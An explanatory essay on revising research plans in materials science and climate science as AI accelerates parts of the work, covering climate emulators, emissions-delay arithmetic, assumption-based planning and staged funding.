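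Suppose a company has a 12-year plan for a new battery material and assumes, based on the 44% figure, that AI will make every stage 1.44 times as fast. The table compares this with separate estimates for each stage. These assume that AI makes proposing and computing ten times as fast, making samples twice as fast, and measuring and improving them three times as fast, and that it does not speed up the other stages. These estimates are guesses, but the company can check each one.

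| Stage | Old plan | 44% faster throughout | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and compute | 12 months | 8 | 1 |
| Make samples | 18 months | 13 | 9 |
| Measure and improve | 18 months | 13 | 6 |
| Scale up | 60 months | 42 | 60 |
| Customers' tests and approval | 36 months | 25 | 36 |
| Total | 144 months | 100 | 112 |

The totals differ by only a year because larger errors in the individual stages partly cancel out. The plan that uses 44% allows 33 months for laboratory work that might take 16, so the company would pay for too many chemists. The plan also allows only 67 months for scaling up and approval, which still take 96. The company would discover that shortfall only after it had promised the material to customers.

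The prediction of one to two years is even less useful for new materials, because scaling up and approval alone take eight years. Anyone who plans to deliver a new material sooner needs to explain how the factory work will get faster.

### A large database of computed crystals

A plan to compute the stability of another few hundred thousand ordinary crystals is obsolete, because most people who would have used the results can get what they need without them. GNoME's predicted structures are already public, and a team that needs a particular type of crystal can generate and screen its own candidates.

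Earlier materials databases were worth paying for. Microsoft trained MatterGen on about 608,000 stable structures from two public collections, the Materials Project and Alexandria, much as Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on measured protein shapes. But another collection of the same kind would add little.

A funder halfway through such a plan should ask what the existing collections leave out. They contain little data on disorder, on how materials behave when hot or damp, or on which recipes fail. A database of 5,000 compounds, with the atomic disorder worked out and a sample measured for each, would probably be more useful than 500,000 further predictions. It would also have revealed many of the A-Lab's mistakes. Building it would take chemists as well as computer time, so the team can't simply transfer the old budget.

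### A hand-run synthesis programme

A programme in which chemists make and test candidates by hand still has a useful goal, but it needs new prices. Suppose a group plans to test 200 candidates at $10,000 each, or $2 million in all. A robotic system would cost $600,000 to set up and $4,000 for each candidate, or $1.4 million. The two methods cost the same at 100 candidates:

$600,000 / ($10,000 − $4,000) = 100

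If a chemist spends another $1,000 worth of time confirming what the robots made, as the A-Lab's experience suggests, the break-even point rises to 120 candidates. The group should still switch for 200 candidates, but a group with 50 should keep working by hand and use AI only to choose the experiments.

Setting up the robots is often the slow part, and it may come to take less work. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) describes AI agents that add automation to an existing laboratory. The agents build a simulation of the equipment, practise each operation in it, and try it on real robots once people approve. In a demonstration, the system made light-emitting particles in 96 small wells. Bai and colleagues have not yet tested whether reusing the skills the system learns will save engineering work.

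A group can also rent time in a robotic laboratory. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, lets scientists submit an experiment from anywhere, see a price and have its robots run it. The US National Science Foundation is funding 20 sites with programmable laboratories, including one described in Maryland Today's *NSF Awards UMD $17.3M to Establish Autonomous Biomanufacturing Lab*. Renting removes most of the set-up cost, so it can make sense for testing 50 candidate materials if the robots can do the chemistry.

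Before changing the budget, the group could have the robots try to make ten compounds it has already made by hand. That would show how many the robots can make and whether their software identifies the products correctly. Whichever method it chooses, the group should record every failed recipe in a standard format, which takes little effort and provides examples that models like DiffSyn lack.

### A ten-year route to a commercial material

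A ten-year plan to bring a new material to market still makes sense, because most of those years go to work that AI has barely changed. The team should re-estimate the cost of the early stages and decide how to use the time saved. Finishing the laboratory work two years early is useful, but the team could instead use some of that time to study more candidates.

Suppose a promising material has a 20% chance of surviving scale-up. A team that takes one candidate forward will then fail four times out of five. With four candidates, the chance that at least one survives is:

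1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

This assumes that the candidates fail for unrelated reasons. Four variations on one compound might all fail because of the same expensive ingredient, so the team should pick candidates that differ in how a factory would make them. Developing four candidates also costs more, though the team can drop the weaker ones after the first trials.

Cheaper discovery also lets a team consider manufacturing much earlier. The team can rule out compounds that need rare elements, or heat that would destroy their structure, before trying to make them. This check would have ruled out the manganese and iron oxide before anyone bought the powders.

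The verdict on the ten-year plan would change if someone showed that AI had shortened scale-up. PoLARIS suggests one way this could happen, since the same equipment can switch from searching for the best recipe to producing the material continuously. That may suit tiny crystals made in a liquid, but steel and battery cells need furnaces and production lines. Radical AI hopes to cut the time from discovery to manufacturing from 10–15 years to a couple of weeks, but in January 2026 it had not begun manufacturing. A planner could watch for the first independent report of a material that went from a laboratory sample to a customer's approved product in half the usual time.

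## Plans for climate research

A climate programme may pay for computer simulations of the climate, measurements that run for decades, and the development of technology that cuts emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2). AI has made some of the simulation work a hundred times cheaper, but it cannot shorten the measurements, and new climate technology still has to pass through the same slow factory stages as any new material. Governments use the results to decide how quickly to cut emissions, and delaying the cuts causes warming that better tools may not be able to reverse.

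### How emulators and hybrid models work

A conventional climate model divides the air and ocean into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat, water and momentum move between them, usually in steps of a few minutes to half an hour. The boxes are often about 100 km wide, much larger than a cloud, so modellers add approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence. Smaller boxes need fewer approximations but far more computation. Halving the width quadruples the number of columns of boxes and halves the time step, so the computation increases about eightfold. Going from 100 km to 3 km multiplies it by roughly 37,000.

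An emulator is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has built a family of emulators called ACE. ACE divides the globe into squares about 100 km wide and the atmosphere into eight layers. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the sea surface temperature to predict the atmosphere six hours later, then starts the next step from that prediction. Ai2 trained some versions on output from SHiELD, a US government physics model, and others on a reanalysis called ERA5. A reanalysis is a record of past weather made by combining measurements with a physics model, and ERA5 is produced by European forecasters.

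Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, and several of them helped build the models. They report that an early version of ACE took about two and a half days to train on four graphics processors, and that one processor could then simulate about 800 years a day. A later version, ACE2, runs about 130 times as fast as SHiELD at a similar level of detail and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year.

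A hybrid model calculates some processes from physics and learns the rest from data. Google's NeuralGCM uses the standard equations for the large-scale movement of air and a neural network for clouds and other processes too small for its grid. CliMA, a project led from California, also calculates radiation from physics, and its model conserves mass and energy. The physical laws will still hold in a warmer world, so only the learned parts have to work in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

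Emulators are fast mainly because they compute less. They track fewer variables and fewer layers of air, and they take time steps of hours rather than minutes. Beucler and colleagues compared the reported speeds of AI and physics models on graphics processors. At the same grid box width, the AI models looked much more efficient, but most of the gap disappeared after accounting for their longer time steps. The figures also exclude the computing needed to train the AI models and produce the training simulations. Planners should therefore expect large reductions in computing for questions that need only a few variables, such as daily temperature and rainfall, and smaller reductions for projects that need the full state of the atmosphere.

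The extra speed is most useful for studying rare events. Suppose a city wants to know how heavy its once-in-a-century rainstorm will be in the 2050s. Five simulations of 30 years contain 150 years of weather and probably only one or two such storms. A hundred simulations would contain about 30, which reduces the random error in their estimated frequency to about 18%. One graphics processor running at ACE's speed could simulate those 3,000 years in four days.

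Running more simulations does not correct an error that all of them share. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) describes an emulator of the US climate model E3SM that couples the atmosphere and ocean and runs about 40 times as fast as the original. It reproduces long-term patterns such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but has trouble with the rarest and most extreme rainfall. If an emulator makes the worst storms 30% too weak, a hundred runs will give a city a precise estimate that is 30% too low.

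### Climates warmer than the training data

The main objection to using AI in climate modelling arises because climate modellers have to predict conditions that nobody has measured, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day. In the RealClimate blog post *AI/ML climate magic?*, Rasmus Benestad (2026) argues that AI can fail because its training data do not represent a warmer climate. He is writing about downscaling, which turns coarse global projections into local ones, but the argument also applies to emulators. He wants AI to complement older statistical methods and fears that administrators will use it to replace them because it is cheaper.

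The broadest test so far supports him. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models from six groups. Each learned from ERA5 data for 1979–2014, then simulated the atmosphere through 2024, given sea surface temperatures. Most matched the average climate better than CM4, a US physics model, though they had the advantage of training on the dataset used to judge them. The organisers then raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2°C and by 4°C. Physics models predict that land would warm more than the ocean under these conditions, but the AI models' results varied widely.

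| AI models | What happened when the oceans were warmer |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Roughly matched CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warmed, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land |

NeuralGCM-HRD's result is consistent with the argument for hybrid models. DLESyM is not a hybrid of this kind, but its developers also raised the land temperatures they supplied, which may have helped.

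All eight models worked without CO2 as an input. CO2 has risen so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and learn when particular El Niños happened, which doesn't help it predict the future. Once Ai2 removed CO2, ACE2.1 could no longer reproduce the warming of recent decades. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), the versions of ACE2 that received CO2 seem to rely more on its steady rise than on sea temperature, so an emulator can match the historical warming for the wrong reason. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) found a related fault. The version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 could not realistically reproduce how the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere responded to past warming. That response largely determines how much the planet will eventually warm.

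Emulators do much better when their training includes simulations of warmer climates. Ai2 trained one version of its emulator on SHiELD simulations with today's CO2, twice as much and four times as much. It then reproduced an unseen simulation with three times as much, including the heaviest rainfall. But this climate lay between the ones in its training. When researchers suddenly quadrupled the CO2, the emulated atmosphere warmed fully within about 90 days, much too fast given how slowly the ocean beneath it warmed, and its energy budget no longer balanced.

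In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), Ai2 added training simulations in which CO2 and ocean temperature changed independently, so that its climate emulator had to learn the effect of each. The new version handled combinations kept out of its training, including a sudden quadrupling of CO2, and needed about 25% fewer training samples than either of the two versions it replaced. Planners who commission training simulations should therefore focus more on the variety of those simulations than on their number.

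Two other tests need few enough resources to include in most plans. The first runs an emulator under the conditions of the distant past. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) gave an ocean emulator the conditions of 6,000 years ago, when sunlight was distributed differently across the seasons. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but was less accurate on interactions deep in the ocean. Further training that improved its ordinary error score did not always improve its results on this test.

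The other test uses the seasons. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict rainfall from data for the cooler season and tested them on the warmer one. They also trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed best after the change of season also performed best in the later climate. The test needs no new simulations. It showed that leading hybrid emulators also get worse as conditions move away from their training data, so keeping some physics does not fully solve the problem.

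Benestad's objection holds for models trained only on the historical record. It is weaker for emulators trained on physics simulations of a warmer world, but those emulators inherit the physics model's errors, and physics models still disagree about how much warming a doubling of CO2 would cause. Downscaling follows the same pattern. In a benchmark cited by Beucler and colleagues, AI trained only on past conditions could underestimate future change, and including warmer climates in the training helped.

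### Kilometre-scale models and CMIP7

Some physics models now use grid boxes only a few kilometres wide, small enough to simulate large storms directly. At the speed of E3SM's rewritten atmosphere model, a very large supercomputer would need months for a century-long run and more than a decade for a set of fifty. A plan to produce such a set with physics models alone is probably obsolete, because an emulator can supply the large-scale weather and another AI model can fill in the local detail.

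Someone still has to run the detailed simulations that these models learn from. Suppose a climate centre had planned ten 30-year runs of one scenario at this resolution, which would occupy the machine for most of a year. It could instead run six ten-year simulations that cover today's climate and several warmer ones, with CO2 and ocean temperature varied separately, then train an emulator on five and test it on the sixth. This would use a fifth of the computer time. If the emulator failed the test, the centre could use some of the remaining time for more training runs. It should not give that time back before the test, because nobody yet knows how much data, or how wide a range of climates, an emulator needs to predict reliably beyond its training.

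The other large simulation effort is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate centres around the world run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results. A smaller set of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, will supply data for the next reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. According to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, groups that study local climate, ice sheets and the effects of warming will also use the data.

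Emulators cannot yet replace the models in CMIP7. One of its core experiments raises CO2 by 1% a year for 140 years, with a fully simulated ocean. Ai2's SamudrACE, which couples an atmosphere emulator to an ocean emulator, simulates about 1,500 years a day but has been trained only on the pre-industrial climate. Emulators also omit many processes that mature models include, such as carbon uptake by plants and oceans. Beucler and colleagues see hybrid models as the nearer-term route into CMIP7, because a modelling centre can replace one part of an existing model at a time. They hope that emulators, after training on a few hundred years of a physics model's output, will later produce large sets of runs with less than 1% of the usual computation.

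Even a perfect emulator would do little to speed up the Fast Track, because its schedule depends on governments. CMIP says it cannot give a definitive timeline until the IPCC approves the dates for its physical science report. Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* reports that governments failed to agree on those dates at five meetings in a row. Some governments want the reports ready for a UN review of climate progress in 2028. Software for sharing the results caused a smaller delay, and CMIP (2026) moved the date when centres could start publishing their data to 1 June.

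A team whose plan depends on CMIP7 should expect the data to be late. It can develop and test its methods on CMIP6 data, and when the new data arrive, it can train an emulator on the results of a centre that had computing time for only a few runs. The emulator would then add runs of the same experiment, which would show how much of the difference between two regions is due to chance, but not whether the centre's model is right.

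### Measurements that nobody can repeat

A team that loses a year of computer runs can repeat them, but if a station fails to measure the air in 2027, nobody can take those measurements later. Ice cores and tree rings preserve traces of only some conditions, usually in less detail than direct measurements.

Long records are also worth much more than short ones. Suppose a team wants to estimate a warming trend from yearly average temperatures that vary randomly by about 0.1°C. The typical error of the trend, per year, is about:

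error = 0.1°C × √(12 / n³)

Here n is the number of years of data. The world has recently been warming by about 0.2°C per decade, so a ten-year record is barely long enough to detect the trend.

| Length of record | Typical error in the trend |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.11°C per decade |
| 20 years | 0.04°C per decade |
| 30 years | 0.02°C per decade |

Real errors are larger because warm and cool years tend to come in groups. But the third decade of a record is clearly worth more than the first, and a funder can get it only after paying for the first two.

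A gap can also damage the record on either side of it. When a new satellite replaces an old one, scientists run both for a while to see how their readings differ. If the old one fails before the new one is running, they may not be able to tell a change in the climate from a difference between the instruments. A false jump of 0.1°C in the middle of a 20-year record would add about 0.075°C per decade to the apparent trend, more than a third of the true warming rate.

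AI makes climate records more useful because it needs them for training and testing. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, argue that AI has done best in fields with plenty of data and a clear way to check the answer, and that climate records are often too short or sparse for this. Their example is the carbon that land takes up and releases. Scientists measure it with about a thousand towers worldwide, each of which covers about a square kilometre. AI models combine the readings with satellite data to estimate what happens everywhere else, but in regions with few towers nobody can tell how accurate the estimates are. A new tower in such a region should be more useful now than before AI, because its readings can improve the estimates and check them.

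New data is also useful because no existing model can have trained on it. Henn and colleagues could test their eight models on 2015–2024 only because people had kept measuring. By 2036 researchers will have measurements from ten more years, probably warmer than any in the current training data, and can use them to see which of today's emulators were right.

AI can still reduce the staff work around the instruments. Suppose a network of stations costs $2 million a year, of which $600,000 pays people to check and process the readings. If AI halves that work, the $300,000 saved each year could fund three more stations at $100,000 each. AI can also help choose where to put them.

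The network can test whether a station is still needed by hiding its past readings and having a model reconstruct them from neighbouring stations' data. If the reconstruction is accurate across twenty years of readings, the station is a candidate for closure. The relationship between neighbouring places may change as the climate warms, though, so it would be sensible to keep some apparently redundant stations to detect this. Closing a station by mistake would lose years of data, which is worse than paying a few years' running costs for one that wasn't needed.

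### New climate technology

Plans to develop batteries, clean steel or machines that remove CO2 from the air mostly follow the same pattern as plans for other new materials. In the battery example from the section on materials, AI cut the laboratory work to 16 months, but scaling up and customer approval still took 96. If a company waited two years and AI then did all the laboratory work instantly, the battery would still arrive eight months later than if the company had started at once. Waiting is therefore a poor choice when the aim is to cut emissions by a fixed date.

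AI helps sooner with technology that already exists. Michalak and Platt describe models that forecast the output of wind and solar farms so that grid operators need less backup from fossil fuels. Such forecasting suits AI because operators learn the true output within hours and can correct the model.

Contrails, the white trails of ice behind planes, cause about a third of aviation's effect on the climate. About 5% of the distance flown produces lasting contrails, and 15% of those cause 80% of contrail warming. Airlines could therefore avoid most of this warming by rerouting less than 1% of the distance they fly. Satellite images show where contrails formed, which gives an AI model plenty of examples to learn from. But nobody can measure how much one contrail warms the planet, because that would require observing the same sky without the plane. A plan for contrail research can therefore budget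 little for predicting where contrails form and should put more into estimating how much warming each one causes.

### Can emissions cuts wait for better AI?

The wait calculation does not apply to emissions cuts as it does to research projects, which lose only time by waiting. If AI will soon make clean energy much cheaper, countries could save money by cutting emissions later, but they would keep adding CO2 to the air in the meantime, and warming depends on the total that people have emitted.

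People emit about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The IPCC's best estimate, from 2021, is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C. Ten more years at today's rate would therefore add:

40 billion tonnes × 10 years = 400 billion tonnes

400 / 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.18°C

The IPCC's likely range for warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 is 0.27–0.63°C, so ten years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year would add between 0.11°C and 0.25°C. This warming would last for centuries after emissions stopped.

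Whether better AI could make up for the delay depends on how fast the later cuts would be. The table assumes that the world could cut emissions steadily to zero in 25 years if it started now.

| Strategy | Total emissions, billion tonnes | Warming added |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and reach zero in 25 years | 500 | 0.23°C |
| Wait ten years, then take 25 years | 900 | 0.41°C |
| Wait ten years, then take 5 years with AI's help | 500 | 0.23°C |
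| Start now, then cut at the faster pace after ten years | 356 | 0.16°C |

AI would have to make the transition five times as fast to cancel out the wait. The world would have to replace its power stations, furnaces and vehicles in five years, and getting permission for a single power line can take longer than that. The last row has the lowest total because a transition that starts now can still use better technology when it arrives.

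The case for delaying emissions cuts is stronger if AI makes it cheap to remove CO2 from the air. Removing 400 billion tonnes would cost $40 trillion at $100 a tonne, which is far below the current cost of capturing CO2 from the air with machines. At $20 a tonne it would cost $8 trillion, which the world could afford over several decades. But nobody knows whether AI can bring the price down that far, the equipment would need vast amounts of clean energy, and people would live with the extra heat in the meantime. It makes sense to fund research on removal while making the emissions cuts that are already cheap. It is more reasonable to delay the most expensive cuts, because a better method could save a lot of money for each extra tonne emitted.

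Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, makes the political argument against waiting for AI. Dotson models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy. In his illustration for the United States, cutting emissions late produces more than four times as much CO2 as cutting them immediately, though he calls the two scenarios stylised. He mainly argues that the technology already exists and that the obstacles are fossil fuel companies and a lack of political will, which AI cannot remove. His argument is convincing for electricity, where wind and solar power are often cheap, but less so for cement, steel and long flights, where clean methods still usually cost more and better engineering would help.

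Dotson also points out that AI uses a lot of electricity, citing a high projection in which US data centres use 600 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, nearly 13% of the country's demand. If gas power stations supplied all of it, at roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would emit 240 million tonnes a year, about 0.6% of world emissions. These emissions matter, but a ten-year delay in cutting the rest would do much more harm.

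### Should short AI timelines change climate priorities?

Some people who expect powerful AI within a few years conclude that work on most other problems has lost much of its value. They argue that AI may solve those problems, cause a disaster that makes them irrelevant, or change the world so much that today's plans stop making sense. On this view, climate funders should favour work that brings benefits soon. That would make adaptation more valuable relative to cutting emissions, because a heatwave warning system starts saving lives in its first summer, whereas an emissions cut in 2027 has most of its effect after 2050.

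The logic is sound, but the size of the shift depends on how confident the funder is that AI progress will be very fast. The example weights earlier gave this a 35% chance. If later technology or upheaval would then cancel the whole benefit of today's emissions cuts, the cuts still keep 65% of their expected value. The warning system keeps nearly all of its value, so its value relative to the cuts rises by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. A funder who thought the two about equal should now choose the warning system, but one who thought the emissions project twice as valuable should still choose that. At 90% confidence the factor would be ten, and almost any near-term project would be the better choice. Forecasts of AI progress differ too much to justify 90% confidence, and very fast progress would not necessarily solve climate change.

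There are several reasons to think that even a factor of 1.5 is too large:

- Progress on climate also needs laws, money and public support. AI might design a better solar cell, but it can also help an oil company find and sell more oil.
- Some damage may be irreversible. Enough warming could commit an ice sheet to melting over centuries, and a new technology might arrive too late to stop it.
- Research groups that close cannot easily restart. If AI brought rapid change, governments would want experienced climate scientists to judge its proposals.
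- Uncertainty about the future also weakens plans for work on AI itself, which may become outdated even sooner.

Adaptation can require long-term work, and emissions cuts can bring near-term benefits. A sea wall is adaptation, but it has to suit the sea level in 2080, so designing it requires the long-term projections that are hardest to make with emulators. Replacing coal power cuts emissions, and it also makes the air cleaner by the next year. A funder who wants earlier benefits should ask when each project will deliver them, regardless of whether it is labeled adaptation or emissions cuts.

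*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint for climate professionals, starts from the possibility that the risks of AI will arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. It suggests three broad scenarios for how AI might develop and explores how climate professionals could prepare for several futures at once, without recommending a single response. It considers changes to the balance between near-term and long-term research, researchers' communication, graduate education, and cooperation with people who work on AI safety.

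Long observation series are worth continuing at all three speeds of progress described earlier. Long simulation projects need review every year or two, because an emulator may be able to do much of the work even if progress is only steady. A study to help a city prepare for heatwaves should go ahead now at any of the three speeds, because the city can act on the results before the difference in speed matters much.

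Researchers who call climate change the greatest threat to humanity now invite an argument about whether AI is worse. They can avoid it by describing the harm directly, for example by citing the 0.18°C of warming from a decade's emissions, which does not depend on how climate change ranks against other risks.

Graduate training is the hardest to adjust because a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish in 2032. A thesis based mainly on running a physics model many times could be obsolete before then. In Skeptical Science's *The AI-Augmented Scientist*, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe describes using an AI agent to write code for simple climate models, which cut projects from hours or days to minutes. He still had to guide the project plans, help develop the tests and review the results. Students need to learn those skills, along with enough physics to notice errors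 such as a model cooling the land as the oceans warm. For a safer thesis, a student might find out where an existing emulator fails, then collect or simulate data to correct it.

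## Writing a plan that holds up if the forecast is wrong

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so every estimate in the software, materials and climate plans could be wrong. A planner can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by finding the few assumptions that could ruin the plan, watching them, and keeping enough money, data and skilled people to change course.

### Assumption-based planning

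RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for this called assumption-based planning. Its client, the US Army, was trying to plan thirty years ahead just as the Cold War ended and old trends stopped being a useful guide. The planner starts with an existing plan instead of a forecast and examines the assumptions behind it (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). Dewar's 2002 book of the same title illustrates the method's five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio.

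1. List the assumptions, meaning the claims about the future that the plan depends on. The guest is free on Friday, the car will start, the evening will be warm and the guest likes seafood.
2. Find the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a major change of plan, and then the vulnerable ones among them, which a plausible event could break before the plan ends. The guest's being free is always load-bearing. It is vulnerable on a first date, but much less so on a spouse's birthday.
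3. Choose signposts. A forecast of rain on Friday morning shows that the assumption about the weather is in trouble.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as having the car repaired.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour in advance whether their car would be free.

An assumption can involve a lot of money without being load-bearing. The Army assumed it would fight alongside allies and had spent heavily preparing for that, but its plan of operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The plan would have failed if the Army's long-range weapons had stopped working, but nobody had written down the assumption that they would keep working.

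Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar suggests showing an outsider the team's list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the team could think of. People enjoy pointing out obvious omissions.

### The assumptions behind the kidney study

In the kidney study from the first section, a team follows 300 patients for three years to find early warning signs of kidney failure. The last row of the table applies only if the team has already cut its staff budget because it expects AI to do most of the programming, statistics, reading and writing.

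| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Load-bearing? | Could it fail within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statistics take 30 person-months | Perhaps $160,000 becomes free, and the study ends a few months early | No | Very likely |
| Recruiting the patients takes a year | Every later date slips | Yes | Yes, though AI is unlikely to be the cause |
| Nobody can find the same warning signs in records that hospitals already hold | Another group overtakes the study's main goal | Yes | Yes |
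| AI cuts the compressible work to a third | The team is 40 person-months short | Yes | Yes, if AI progress stalls |

The statistician's time is one of the two largest lines in the budget, but the study would still work if almost any error were made in estimating it. The assumption about hospital records isn't in the budget, but an error there is the most likely to change the study's purpose.

The last row shows how improving a plan can add new weak points. Dewar gives the example of a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its own factory in a novel way, and so starts to depend on equipment deliveries and interest rates that did not matter before. A team that cuts its staff because of AI likewise replaces a cautious assumption with one that can fail.

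### Three signposts and what each one triggers

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but one of their own examples shows how difficult this is. They asked how the Army would know that the United Nations was taking over as the world's policeman, and concluded that no single peacekeeping mission would be enough evidence. The planner has to decide beforehand how many would be enough.

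The same applies to AI. A company's demonstration of a new model is ambiguous evidence, and the company has a reason to make the model look good. The kidney team can get clearer evidence by timing its staff on the same five tasks with each new generation of models, including the time spent checking the output.

| Speed assumption | Signpost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI will cut the compressible work to a third | At month 42, the five tasks still take more than half of the old staff time | Hire a statistician for the last 12 months from a $96,000 reserve |
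| AI will cut it to a third and no further | In two tests in a row, the tasks take less than a tenth of the old time | Leave the junior researcher's post unfilled and spend the money on more blood tests |
| Nobody will reach the goal in less than five years | A paper reports warning signs that also hold up in patients from a hospital the authors had not used to find them | Check those signs in the study's own patients, and change the goal from finding warning signs to confirming them |

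The date in the first row is counted back from the final analysis, which starts in month 54. If hiring takes six months and the new statistician needs six more to learn the data, month 42 is the last useful time to decide.

Dewar and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide which actions can wait. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough to act on, or if the team could act quickly after the assumption failed. Otherwise the team should act now. Hiring the statistician can wait because the tests give enough warning. The team should freeze a spare blood sample at each visit from the start, because if a rival names a new warning sign in year four, nobody can go back and collect blood from year one. At $10 a sample, 2,100 samples would cost $21,000, less than 2% of the budget.

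The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, applies similar logic to a much larger problem, proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure. It argues that this would have been extremely expensive with the AI it considered, but could suddenly become affordable. It therefore recommends measuring the cost regularly instead of starting early. It also recommends fixing government procurement now, because slow purchasing will delay new software whenever it arrives.

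### Does the method work?

Dewar and colleagues retell how the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. Shell's planners realised that a thaw between the Soviet Union and the West could end Europe's informal 35% limit on Soviet gas, and that cheap Soviet supplies would then lower prices. They listed people who might lead such a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev came to power and made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

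Shell had already hedged by working to make the platform cheaper and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices while its competitors were buying them. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

The account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario planning, and people tend to retell the cases that went well. Dewar describes a less successful one. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar and colleagues also concede that nobody can prove a planning method in the short term, or from a single plan with no rival to compare it with. The case for the method is therefore mostly that a team can list its assumptions in a few days, and finding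 even one it had missed would be worth the effort.

### Paying for a project in stages

A funder who irrevocably promises all of a project's money at the start can't adjust the funding when a signpost appears. Paying in stages gives the funder what economists call a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. The funder uses that right at a stage gate, a review where they compare the project with written criteria and then pay for the next stage, change it or stop.

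A project costs $4 million, of which $1 million pays for the first year. Its result will be worth $6 million, unless another group overtakes it in that year, in which case it will be worth $1 million. The chance of this is 40%. If the funder commits everything at the start, the expected gain is zero:

0.6 × $6 million + 0.4 × $1 million − $4 million = 0

If the funder can stop after a year, it loses only $1 million when the project is overtaken, and the expected gain becomes:

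0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $1 million = $0.8 million

The general rule is:

value of being able to stop = chance of being overtaken × (remaining cost − remaining value)

Staging has its own costs. Panels have to meet, work slows down while they decide, and good people leave for jobs that don't depend on next year's review. If these costs add up to $400,000, staging is worthwhile only when the chance of being overtaken is above 20%. That chance is probably above 20% now for a plan in pure mathematics, but well below it for a plan to measure rainfall for ten years.

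Gates also have to come at the right time. Stopping the kidney study after two years of visits would save a year of the nurse's pay but lose the results the visits were meant to produce. It is sensible to place gates before the first patient enrols and after the last visit. A gate is useless if the panel never stops anything. Panels find it hard to stop a project they approved, so it helps to write the stopping rule into the grant.

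There is a good argument for doing the opposite and funding scientists for a long time with few conditions. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026), a report by the White House's science adviser, cites the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives selected scientists roughly $10 million over seven years and tolerates early failure. One study found that these scientists published high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists on federal grants and were more likely to explore new subjects. The institute picks people for their promise, and no comparison can fully correct for that. But it makes sense that scientists who must pass a review every year would choose work that produces results within a year.

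Kratsios and Vought (2026) try to combine the two in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a memo setting US agencies' priorities for their 2028 research budgets. They want more grants of five years or more, with all the money set aside in the first year, but with periodic reviews after which the agency may withdraw it. This removes some of the paperwork while still letting the funder stop early. Scientists still risk losing the money, so how bold they will be depends on how clearly the agency says when it would withdraw it.

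A funder can also make a long commitment to people and a short one to their methods. Buzzard's grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem kept much of its value after Claude proved the theorem because it paid for more than the proof. Kratsios gives the example of another project, to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. More than twenty people worked on it for 18 months and got stuck. In September 2025 a startup using AI completed the job in three weeks. A grant that paid only on completion would have left the twenty people with nothing, though they had chosen the problem and done the early work. A grant tied to a milestone therefore needs a clause about what happens if someone else reaches it.

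### Doing the fixed-duration work first

Changing the order of the work can be the easiest way to hedge. For example, a project has 24 months of fixed-duration work and 36 months of compressible work at today's speed, and the team does them one after the other. AI progress might stall, halve the remaining compressible work every year, or eliminate that work by the end of year two. The last column uses example weights of 15%, 50% and 35% for these three cases.

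| Plan | AI stalls | AI halves the work yearly | AI removes the work by year two | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now with frozen tools | 60 months | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait two years, then start | 84 | 57 | 48 | 58 |
| Do the fixed-duration work now and the rest afterwards | 60 | 33 | 24 | 34 |

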